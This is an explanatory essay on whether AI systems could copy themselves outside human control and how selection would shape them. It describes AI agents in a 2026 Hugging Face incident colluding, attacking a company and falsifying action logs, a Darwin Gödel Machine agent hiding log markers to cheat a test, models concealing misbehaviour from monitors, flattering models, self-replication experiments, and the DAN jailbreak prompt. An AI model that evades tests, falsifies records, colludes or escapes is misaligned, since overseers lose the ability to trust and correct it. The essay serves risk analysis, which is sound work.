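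A single copy with an advantage may still disappear by chance. By Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, its chance of spreading is roughly twice its advantage, or about 20% for a 10% advantage. But if one in a million systems has that advantage, ten million systems will include about ten of them, and the chance that at least one of their lines survives is close to 90%.

The time this takes depends on how quickly new copies replace old ones:

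| Length of a generation | 10% advantage (145 generations) | Doubling relative to the rest (20 generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 seconds (sending one terabyte at 10 gigabits a second) | 32 hours | 4.4 hours |
| One hour | 6 days | 20 hours |
| One day | Nearly 5 months | 20 days |
| One week | 2.8 years | 4.6 months |
| 100 days | 40 years | 5.5 years |

The shortest times apply only if new copies keep replacing ones that disappear. A system that expands into empty machines soon runs out of them, which is why a variant with a 3% advantage barely gained on the rest in the earlier example of ten million machines. A variant with a much larger advantage could spread to most of the machines before they filled up. If it appeared in one of the 1,024 copies present after the tenth doubling, and made three new copies each time the others made one, it would end up on roughly 70% of them.

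People might notice and stop a variant, but probably not early. A variant with a 10% advantage spends about 97 of the 145 generations below 1% of the population. In a population of ten million, 1% is already 100,000 systems, and the harm they could do depends on their number and abilities, not their share.

Operators could also keep the number of generations low. A reader of Yudkowsky's post described a plan for bacteria in which each new release carries a toxin and the gene that resists it, so it kills the previous release along with any mutants. A company that replaced every copy of its system from a master file after ten generations would have a similar effect. A variant with a 10% advantage per generation would grow only about 2.6-fold before each replacement, and one that doubled its share each generation would go from one in a million copies to about one in a thousand. This only works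 if the company can reach every copy, which it can't do with systems that have escaped.

### How good the filter has to be

Because rarity only delays a variant's spread, a filter helps mainly by making it likely that no dangerous system gets through. If developers around the world test 10,000 systems, 100 of which are dangerous, and the tests have a 99% chance of catching each dangerous one, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes. If the tests have a 99.9% chance of catching each one, that figure is still almost 10%.

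Biologists don't expect perfect containment either. According to *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*, an escape rate of zero may be impossible to achieve or guarantee, but combined safeguards can reduce the rate to one cell in 10 billion. The US National Institutes of Health suggest a limit of one in 100 million. Even at one in 10 billion, a trillion cells would include about 100 that escaped. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* states that if a single gene controls the lethal circuit, escape mutants are almost certain to appear in populations large enough for use in a field.

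AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because they have far fewer variants to check than there are bacteria in a field. They could also combine safeguards. Two safeguards that each miss one case in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million if they fail independently, but the second adds no protection if the same fault defeats both.

### Passing by luck and passing by recognising the test

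More testing helps if a dangerous system passes by luck. A system that misbehaves at random in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials, but only about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000. But a system that behaves well whenever it detects the conditions of the test will pass any number of trials.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria ran into both problems. He was studying how digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Tierra, cope with frequent mutations. Some organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to prevent such improvements so that he could study resistance to harmful mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If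 the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. The rates still rose, because organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

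Luck was enough because the system tested an organism only when it had a new mutation. If a variant with a 10% advantage passes half the time, a single test halves its numbers, and it recovers its share in about seven generations. If it had to pass in every generation, its numbers would fall by 45% per generation relative to the rest, and it would soon disappear. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the live population and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors, which an initial filter does not do.

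*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) traces the episode to research published in 2001 and treats it as a real example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI system plans ahead, behaving well in a controlled environment so that people will let it out. Ofria's organisms needed only a trait that the test failed to detect.

The training method may also matter. A reader of Muehlhauser's post quoted DeepMind researchers who had studied agents in simple simulated worlds. Black-box optimisation, which searches for high-scoring behaviour without examining how the agent works, produced agents that hid their behaviour and disabled their off-switch. Two other training methods did not lead to either behaviour.

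Ofria's experience is weaker evidence about a single round of testing, because the evasive organisms evolved over many rounds, each of which removed mutants that failed. A developer who tests once would let such a system through only if training had already produced it. Companies that repeatedly test and retrain their models are closer to Ofria's position, though they go through far fewer generations. The 32 anecdotes also don't show how often tests fail in this way, because Lehman and colleagues selected them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

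A candidate can also damage the test. In another of the anecdotes, a program called GenProg evolved repairs for faulty software, and researchers scored each candidate repair by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring program then gave perfect marks to it and to other candidates, so the test no longer filtered out bad repairs.

### Why escaped systems are not a random sample

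The systems that end up copying themselves outside human control may be very different from the ones that developers tested. Suppose 1,000 systems are in use and ten of them have an undetected tendency to copy themselves elsewhere. Each of the ten has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping in a given year, while each of the other 990 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The ten make up 1% of the systems but account for about 91% of the expected escapes.

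Hanson's frontier colonists are unusual for the same reason. People who prefer to stay at home don't become colonists, however numerous they are. This weakens the comparison between feral AI systems and feral dogs, which keep much of the docility of their tame ancestors. If systems escape because they are less docile than the rest, the average docility of commercial models is weak evidence of how docile the escaped systems are.

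How the systems escape matters, though. If a thief steals a model's weights, or an employee installs them on the wrong machine, the model's own tendencies may play no part. A thief would presumably choose a capable model, and a careless employee might copy any model. Systems that escaped in these ways could be as docile as the average system, at least at first.

### When every copy comes from one system

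If a developer releases only one system and everyone who copies it checks the hash, there is no rare variant to spread over the 145 generations. The nanodevice example likewise needs a mutation, and Hanson's colonists need to differ in what they value. One round of selection also creates no new designs. If no existing variant could do serious harm by itself, selection would only produce more copies, though large numbers of copies can do harm too.

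Developers can also test one system far more thoroughly than they can test thousands. Suppose testers have a million hours, and a fault appears at random about once in 1,000 hours. If they divide the time among 10,000 systems, each gets 100 hours, and testers have about a 90% chance of missing the fault in any system that has it. If they spend all the time on one system that has the fault, they will almost certainly find it. The extra hours don't help with a fault that appears only outside the tests.

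If the chosen system had a fault, every copy would have it from the start. For example, a shut-off that fails on a particular input would fail in every copy that received that input. If the fault had instead begun in a rare variant and spread by selection, people would have had some time to respond. However, because the copies share the fault, one correction could repair them all, provided the developer could still reach every copy.

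The defence is strongest while one company holds the only copies. If the company publishes the weights and a million people run them, one person can introduce a variant by removing the shut-off routine and letting the altered system copy itself. That variant would start as one copy in a million.

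## Whether AI systems already copy themselves outside human control

A model without a shut-off routine can spread only if it can copy itself and find machines to run on. Hendrycks and Müller's group expect AI systems to do both eventually. Boudry agrees that this would be dangerous but thinks it is further off. So they disagree partly about what AI systems can already do. Tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on this.

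### What an independent population would need

To evolve in the ecosystem scenario, where copying goes on without human control, AI systems would need to meet four conditions:

1. A system can start a working copy of itself without a person's help, and the copy can do the same.
2. The copies have computing power that the developer can't switch off. They might rent it or take over other people's machines.
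3. The copying continues for several generations.
4. The copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and these differences affect how well they spread.

The first three would be enough for a system to spread out of control. It would evolve only if it also met the fourth.

Rana and Singh want developers to check for such a population before they release a system. Besides the five properties that an inspector could look for, they propose thresholds for release:

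- The system doesn't obtain rented computing power on its own.
- It doesn't deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant carries a digital signature, and someone can revoke it.
- It runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.
- Someone independent logs its high-risk actions.
- It passes shutdown tests, specified in advance, under conditions unlike those of its training.

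Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and adapters, so that an investigator could tell which variant descends from which. Most of these thresholds are safeguards that are either in place or not, and Rana and Singh don't say how much copying or variation would be too much.

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R. For AI systems, R would be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. If R is below 1, the line of copies dies out. An escaped system with an R of 0.8 would lead to four further copies on average (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on).

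Variation can keep a line from dying out. If each new copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying a change that raises R above 1, and each escape produces four new copies, about one escape in 250 would produce such a variant. An animal virus that spreads poorly among people can cause an epidemic in the same way. If every copy is identical, the line dies out unless conditions change.

### Tests of self-replication

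The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested many of the skills these conditions require. *RepliBench* describes its 20 evaluations of four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. One evaluation also checks whether the copy can make further copies.

In the first results, from 2025, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. This threshold is low, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. The models used computing providers' websites well but failed completely at the identity checks that financial services require. Some detected that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, so a low score doesn't always show a lack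 of ability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to start copies on new machines and keep them running.

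The institute thought these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages and only one attempt at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It could often try again, but each failure might alert someone. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all separately might still fail to combine them.

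The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, likewise concluded that current systems couldn't combine the skills needed to escape human control over long periods in real environments. But some experiments have tested the whole process of copying. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that 11 of 32 systems could, when told to, make a separate running copy of themselves on a test device they could already access. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model told to copy itself could spread across deliberately insecure machines for three generations, passing on the same weights and prompt each time.

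These experiments nearly meet the first and third conditions, except that people gave the order and provided the machines. They don't meet the fourth, because the copies had the same weights and prompts. They also provide little evidence about how long copies would survive on well-defended machines. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments in the 2026 experiment to "soft jelly" and expected even moderate monitoring to make a large difference.

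In October 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to replicate without a data centre. According to *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an account of the research in a Banyan Hill investment newsletter, Anthropic's researchers ran a model with 26 billion weights on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-token answer would take nearly 13 minutes. Each copy needed all 15 boxes, so someone who controlled 10,000 boxes could run fewer than 700 copies.

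In another of Anthropic's experiments, a larger model tried to install a smaller one on eight simulated devices that the researchers had made easy to enter. It reached all eight in four trials and seven in the fifth. But the larger model did all the spreading, and the smaller models it installed hadn't shown that they could spread further. Anthropic's researchers estimated that small models could have that ability by the end of 2026.

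A system might also pay for its machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The agent could in principle use the money to rent computers, but it would still have to get a copy of itself running on them.

Systems must also attempt to replicate, and the evidence that they do is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute said in its December report that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But Müller and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues as showing that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. Air and colleagues mention another study, in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when under pressure to keep a service running.

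These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the experiments, nobody told the systems to copy themselves, but the researchers had built situations in which copying was useful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test of this kind, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service that an agent is running. Such tests show what might lead a system to replicate, but not how often those conditions would arise in ordinary use.

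Two leading developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then removed it, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases. The thresholds that Rana and Singh propose would make release depend on this ability again.

### The Hugging Face incident

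The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved more AI agents than any of these experiments, and it affected a real company. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

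OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take a test of hacking ability. They were supposed to work in isolation, but some had tasks that turned out to be impossible and began looking for ways to cheat. One found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

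The message board grew quickly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on it, and after six hours 76 had. Each of these agents was already running when it found the board, so sharing messages didn't amount to reproduction. The board also grew because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

One handover looked more like descent. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent appeared with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but with a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent went on to assign work to hundreds of others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the new agent a "successor", which describes its role well, but it wasn't the first agent's offspring because OpenAI had launched both. It inherited the first agent's notes, but the first agent's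 success in collecting them didn't cause any new agent to exist.

| Condition | Did the agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Copying without human help | No, OpenAI launched them |
| Independent computing power | In part: they ran commands on outside machines they had broken into, but the models themselves still ran at OpenAI |
| Several generations | No, although one agent inherited another's notes |
| Inherited differences that affect spread | Not among the agents, although some techniques spread more widely than others |

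The techniques meet the conditions for selection better than the agents do. Some agents developed a way to falsify part of the record of their actions, improved it several times and posted it on the board. About 7% of the agents whose records METR studied eventually used it. In Dawkins's broad sense, the technique was a replicator, and better versions could replace worse ones. This was a small case of cultural evolution, with the agents as hosts. It lasted only a few days, and the agents designed the improvements deliberately.

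The board itself probably wasn't inherited from earlier agents. OpenAI had erased a previous board on 6 July, and agents set up a new one two days later. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal research model, so the most likely explanation is that they shared a tendency to set up boards. If training had rewarded agents for using such boards, the tendency would have passed into the weights, but METR didn't investigate the tendency's origin.

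The shared weights may also explain why the agents behaved so similarly. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined the attack. Even if the agents had been able to reproduce, they varied too little in their willingness to join for selection to have had much effect. They did take on different roles, such as coordinator or recruiter, depending on their tasks, budgets and messages.

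Most of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. No single failure or decision could have stopped an independent population in this way.

METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI reported that agents broke into more of its own systems in the following days. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents made mistakes. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the incident as its main example and reaches much the same classification. It counts breaking out of a closed environment and breaking into other people's systems as things AI has already done, and full escape as still hypothetical.

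The incident weakens the conclusion that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached five months earlier. The agents combined several skills for days in a real environment, though they had help from one another and a lot of OpenAI's computing power. They also exposed a problem with Rana and Singh's thresholds. The sandbox failed and some agents falsified their records, so a log of risky actions is reliable only if the agents can't alter it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one investigator called the incident "a major warning shot". It is a stronger warning about agents that cooperate against their instructions than about agents that evolve.

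### The comparison with computer viruses

Computer viruses, which attach themselves to other programs, and worms, which spread between machines by themselves, have met the first three conditions for decades. They make working copies without their authors' help, use other people's machines and continue for many generations. But their designs have come mostly from people.

In the first version of the Code Red worm, released in 2001, every copy searched the same list of internet addresses in the same order, so most attempts were on machines that other copies had already tried. About a week later, a version appeared in which each copy searched different addresses, and it infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Its copies inherited this advantage and spread much further than the first version, but a programmer had made the improvement.

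Accidental copying errors contribute little useful variation to computer viruses, because random changes usually break ordinary programs, as they do other human designs. Tom Ray avoided this problem in his simulation Tierra by giving his programs a language in which altered code often still worked, and he introduced copying errors deliberately. Virus writers had no reason to use such a language or to add copying errors.

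Polymorphic computer viruses use a routine written by a person to scramble their code differently in each copy, so that security software can't recognise them by their appearance. This variation doesn't accumulate, because each new copy scrambles the code afresh and the underlying instructions stay the same.

Viruses are therefore evidence for both sides. Decades of copying in the open produced no new complex designs without human authors, which supports Boudry and Friederich, but those who fear AI replication can point to the harm viruses did anyway. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime, viruses and similar attacks at trillions of dollars a year, though he thinks society largely manages it by finding and repairing weaknesses.

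AI systems would be much easier to notice than most viruses because they would have to send far more data to copy themselves. The Slammer worm of 2003 was only 376 bytes long. In comments to reporters, O'Reilly imagined an AI system sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine, more than 250 million times as much data. Each copy would take more than two hours over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second. Smaller models would be quicker to send but would probably be less capable. O'Reilly also knew of no malicious software that had spread with its own language model outside the laboratory. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) likewise describes the threat in Anthropic's warning as less novel than it seems.

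The main difference is that an AI system could do the programmer's work. A person had to correct the fault in Code Red, while a capable agent might notice such a fault and repair it in the next copy. The research that Banyan Hill describes tested part of this process. Successive instances of a small model tried to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, and each received notes on what the previous one had tried. Such notes could make one line of copies more successful than another. If escaped systems did this, they would meet the fourth condition, which viruses have met only with human help.

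### Prompts and personas that people copy

A prompt can spread among AI systems without anyone copying the weights. In late 2022, ChatGPT users began sharing a prompt that told it to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who ignored the usual restrictions. When OpenAI's changes stopped one version from working, users wrote and shared new ones, often with version numbers. This satisfies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because the prompts varied, people copied the text, and versions that worked spread further than those that didn't.

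Personas can spread in a similar way. A user who likes a chatbot's manner can ask it to describe its character, save the description and give it to a different company's chatbot. If the second chatbot rewrites the description before the user passes it on, a new variant appears. The same text may produce a different character in each model, much as one gene can have different effects in different animals.

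The reproduction number, R, applies here too. Suppose one user in 50 posts a persona's description online, and each post persuades 60 people to try it. Each user then leads to 1.2 new users on average, so the persona spreads. If a variant includes a request to share it, and one user in 25 does so, its R is 2.4. In the tenth round, one initial user of the first version would have led to about six new users, and one of the second to more than 6,000, provided that enough people remained who hadn't seen it. Chain letters, which have no intelligence, have spread for generations through similar requests.

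This is replication, but a weak example of AI systems copying themselves, because people make the copies and AI companies and users supply the computing power. Relying on people doesn't prevent evolution, as bturtel argues about published models, but the persona stops spreading if people lose interest. Each user can decide whether to pass it on, although nobody controls all the copies.

Air and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which Cohen and colleagues designed a prompt that spread like a computer worm among applications built on language models, without anyone choosing to copy it. If the models that passed on such a prompt also rewrote it, the variants that spread best could become more common even though the models' weights stayed the same.

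As with the models on Hugging Face, counting users wouldn't show whether selection is shaping personas. Researchers would also need to know which description came from which. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would help with prompts that developers manage, but users can send a persona from one company's chatbot to another's in an ordinary text message.

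## Which traits selection would favour

Selection would favour very different traits depending on how a system spreads. A chatbot persona spreads if users like it enough to pass it on, while a computer worm spreads if it gets into more machines. Hendrycks expects selection to reward selfishness, and Boudry and Friederich expect it to reward obedience. Who is right depends partly on whether people decide how many times a system is copied and partly on how easily the system can mislead them.

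### Capability and deception

Harris considers what happens when AI systems can fool the people who allocate computing power. He divides a program's fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

where f_C comes from real capability and f_D comes from deceiving evaluators. In his model, any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and programs pass on the two traits independently. If fitness has an upper limit and programs sometimes leave locked copies, average fitness approaches the highest value within reach. The total is highest only when both parts are, so the population becomes as capable and as deceptive as it can.

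Suppose the most capable honest programs leave 1.5 copies per generation and deception adds 0.3. Equally capable deceivers would then leave 1.8 copies, or 1.2 times as many. If one program in a million were such a deceiver and the rest were equally capable but honest, deceivers would make up half of the population after about 76 generations.

Harris's conclusion depends less on adding the two parts of fitness than on assuming that deception increases fitness. If Harris multiplied the parts instead, fitness would still be highest when both parts were at their highest. But if evaluators catch deceivers often enough, f_D is highest for a program that doesn't deceive, and the same theorem predicts honesty. Boudry believes that AI companies are in this position, because they retrain models that deceive.

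It also matters whether capability and skill at deception are independent. If a program had to give up some capability to become a better deceiver, selection would favour the mixture with the largest total, which might include no deception. In practice, the two traits could well support each other, since a more capable program could probably tell more convincing lies.

Harris also works out when rising fitness benefits people. He defines μ(f) as the average usefulness to people of programs with fitness f. If μ is continuous and bounded, the expected usefulness of the population approaches μ(f\*), where f\* is the highest fitness within reach, but this isn't necessarily the highest usefulness. In the example, programs with a fitness of 1.5 might be worth 10 units each, while those with a fitness of 1.8 are worth only 6 because they deceive. Usefulness would then fall as the fitter programs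 took over the population.

The theorem also fails if there is no limit to the harm one program can do. If one program in a billion causes a catastrophe and people run ten million new programs a day, they should expect a catastrophe about every 100 days, even if nearly all the programs are excellent. Harris adds up the usefulness of each program separately, so his result doesn't cover harm that programs cause only by acting together.

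### Whether objective tests would help

Harris suggests allocating computing power according to performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement. Selection would then no longer specifically favour skill at deceiving people, though he accepts that programs might still find ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence about which traits selection would favour, because automatic tests largely determine which of its language-model agents have offspring. Selection improved the agents' abilities, raising the best score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. However, Lo and Zhao recount that one agent cheated to get a perfect score on another test. It removed the markers in its log that researchers were using to detect when it falsely claimed to have used a tool. Although the scoring was automatic,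 the trick hid a fault from the people who relied on the score. This single case doesn't show how often selection would spread such behaviour.

Reward hacking may also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, cite a study in which models trained to exploit coding tests later behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks. If that happened under selection, a flawed test could make harmful behaviour more common even if the test never rewarded it directly. They also cite an experiment that penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

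A system that searches for its own improvements reaches the wrong target faster if its evaluator is mistaken. In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, a lineage grows fastest when a certain fraction of its members chooses one of two actions. Suppose the best fraction is 0.6, the lineage starts at 0.4, and a mistaken evaluator rewards it for approaching 0.7. With the settings of their main simulation, the lineage closes about a third of the remaining gap to 0.7 per generation if it tries one variant each time, and about half if it tries ten. The lineage improves steadily by the evaluator's measure, but at 0.7 it grows about 2.3% less per generation than it would at 0.6, and trying more variants doesn't help.

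Selection on real results can correct the population if some members already have the best behaviour. If these members start as one in 10,000, they take roughly 400 generations to become half of the population. A nearly correct target of 0.61 reduces growth per generation by only about 0.02%, so the correction takes about 44,000 generations. The best behaviour in this model is whatever makes the lineage grow fastest, so the correction helps people only if growth depends on results they want.

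### Two models that OpenAI withheld or withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and later concluded that this had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The ratings rewarded answers for pleasing people as well as for helping them, much as f_D adds to f_C in Harris's model. Boudry himself says that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers makes AI systems obedient and helpful, sometimes to the point of sycophancy.

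OpenAI acted earlier with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving it before release in September 2026 because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. In both cases the company acted against a trait that might have helped a model spread, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But GPT-4o's flattery got past the company's tests, and users noticed it because it was so exaggerated. If ratings rise with flattery until users notice it, the most successful model will flatter them slightly too little for them to notice. Neither case shows whether flattery or overreach has become more common over successive models. To show that, researchers would have to measure the same trait in each model and find out whether it affected which models people kept or built on.

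### Selecting for good conduct

An agent often has to choose between completing a task and obeying a rule that conflicts with it. Brennan and colleagues model a lineage whose copies all face this choice. In each generation, the environment rewards either completing the task or obeying the rule, and copies that made the other choice leave no offspring.

Suppose the environment rewards doing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. As in Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, the lineage grows fastest if its copies split in the same proportion, with 80% doing the task and 20% following the rule. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but some copies always survive.

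If a closed test environment rewards only completed tasks, the fastest-growing lineage is one whose copies never follow the rule. Brennan and colleagues suggest that the attack on Hugging Face could be understood this way. The agents' only measure of success was capturing a hidden "flag" from a target program, and the intended route was closed for 30–40% of the targets. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

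A designer could give the agent a second goal, good conduct, with a fixed weight. The agent would then break the rule whenever the task was valuable enough. In one example, where good conduct is worth 2.5, an agent with the best available weights usually breaks the rule once the task's value exceeds 3.4, even though people never reward it for doing so.

An agent that learns how often people reward each action in each situation does better, and eventually follows the rule wherever people always insist on it. Later training that rewards only completed tasks can undo this, but it takes longer if the agent has learned from people for longer and keeps all of that experience. Brennan and colleagues tested these ideas on small neural networks. They don't claim that deployed language models work the same way, but they propose an experiment on language models that could help settle the question.

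Harsh penalties for bad conduct can also backfire. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, compare four types of system when people penalise those they judge to be serving themselves. The penalty, π, is the fraction of its copies that a penalised system loses. In their example:

- The self-directed type pays no other cost, but evaluators mistakenly clear it 10% of the time.
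- The compliant type gives up 10% of its copies to behave well, and evaluators mistakenly penalise it 10% of the time.
- The pretending type gives up 15% to look compliant and is never penalised.
- The escaping type gives up 20% to copy itself where people have no control.

The table shows how many copies each type leaves relative to an unpenalised self-directed system, with the highest figure in each row in bold.

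| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

A weak penalty leaves selfishness profitable. A very strong one also hurts compliant systems, because evaluators sometimes penalise them by mistake, while pretenders avoid it. In general, compliance does best only if

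c / (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (d − c) / (ε(1 − c))

where c is the cost of complying, ε is the evaluators' error rate, and d is the cost of pretending or escaping, whichever is lower. Here the penalty has to be between about 12% and 56%. If evaluators halved their error rate to 5%, any penalty above about 11% would work. But if pretending cost no more than complying, no penalty would. Developers may therefore gain more from accurate tests that are expensive to fool than from harsher penalties.

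### What spreads without human selection

In Tierra, programs reproduced whether or not people liked them. Tom Ray's first program had 80 instructions, while some parasites had only 45 and could therefore reproduce faster. When parasites became common, they ran short of neighbours to exploit and lost much of their advantage.

Selection in Tierra favoured fast copying and the ability to exploit or resist other programs. If escaped AI systems faced similar pressures, they might lose features that slowed their copying, such as hash checks. Smaller models, which are quicker to send, might also have an advantage. A small model that couldn't break into machines by itself might still spread by using tools left behind by a larger one, just as parasitic programs in Tierra used their neighbours' code. But the programs in Tierra had few abilities to lose, so they provide little evidence about which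 of an AI system's many skills would survive.

Lo and Zhao also estimate how quickly good behaviour could disappear once human control ended. If helping people reduced the number of copies a system made by 5% per generation and brought it no benefit, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems would fall to about 8% of its initial value in 50 generations. Feral AI systems with hourly generations could therefore lose most of the docility their developers had bred into them in little more than two days. This would require a selfish variant to exist already or arise later.

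Their main result is more hopeful, since it suggests that selection could favour helping people. Copies that share weights and computers can all fail together, and they may need people to restore them. If people restore the most helpful systems first, a lineage gains from having some helpful copies, even though helping puts each of those copies at a disadvantage in normal times. Helping humanity in general wouldn't be enough, because rival lineages would benefit equally. The effect also requires that people can tell which systems helped them and that the systems still depend on people for repairs.

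Those conditions might not last. AI systems could learn to restore themselves, or become so numerous that human help made little difference to each one. Judging which systems have been helpful also takes effort, and people who leave this work to others would still get most of the benefits. In one simulation where AI systems could partly restore themselves, they became helpful enough for the human population to keep growing in 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. Early luck made a large difference. In one run, five early failures slowed the AI systems and people prospered, while in another there was only one early failure and the human population dwindled. The 52% figure depends on the values chosen for the simulation, so it isn't a forecast.

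### When identical copies act as a group

Lo and Zhao assume in their main model that each copy acts independently, but identical copies might make sacrifices for one another. Kin selection favours a sacrifice when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the gain to the recipients and c is the loss to the copy making the sacrifice. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so selection could favour one copy's deletion if it allows two others to run, because that leaves more copies of the same kind. If the copies in a group have no heritable differences, selection can't favour one over another, and competition takes place between groups.

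Shulman gives several reasons why brain emulations might accept deletion. Some might see a copy as a continuation of themselves. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might care more about a shared cause than their own survival, as some soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own descendants would want them to help one another.

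Shulman thinks groups like this might multiply output several times over by using a fresh copy of an emulation at its most alert for each short task. Selection would then favour loyalty to the group and willingness to be deleted for it. It might also favour restraint in copying, because a group that made too many copies of its best workers would drive down the price of their work.

Such groups might take risks that individuals wouldn't. Shulman imagines a war in which the attacker would lose 90% of its population to retaliation. Each person who cared about their own survival would face a 90% chance of death, whereas a group of emulations could later replace its lost copies. But rival groups could also form joint teams of copies to inspect each other's territory and enforce treaties, which might prevent such a war.

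It isn't clear that language models would care about their copies the way emulations of people might. According to Brennan and colleagues' account of METR's investigation, some agents in the Hugging Face incident helped others without benefiting themselves, and some refused to take part. But selection between groups had not produced this behaviour. A copy willing to be deleted for the group would not necessarily be willing to let people shut down the whole group.

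Groups could also include humans. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) considers whether separate replicators might come to share reproductive prospects, so that selection acts on them together. It warns that human and AI reproduction could become closely linked even as people lost autonomy. It therefore recommends separately measuring how well AI systems reproduce and how well people are doing.

### Resistance and the arms race

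If some AI systems escaped, attempts to remove them could favour those hardest to remove. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to how widespread antibiotic use promotes resistance in bacteria. They conclude that imperfect control of an evolving AI would select for the ability to get around that control.

Suppose there are ten million escaped copies, ten of which are resistant. In each round, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, and every survivor then makes nine new copies. The ordinary population shrinks tenfold per round, while the resistant population grows fivefold. After seven rounds, there are about 781,000 resistant copies and one ordinary copy.

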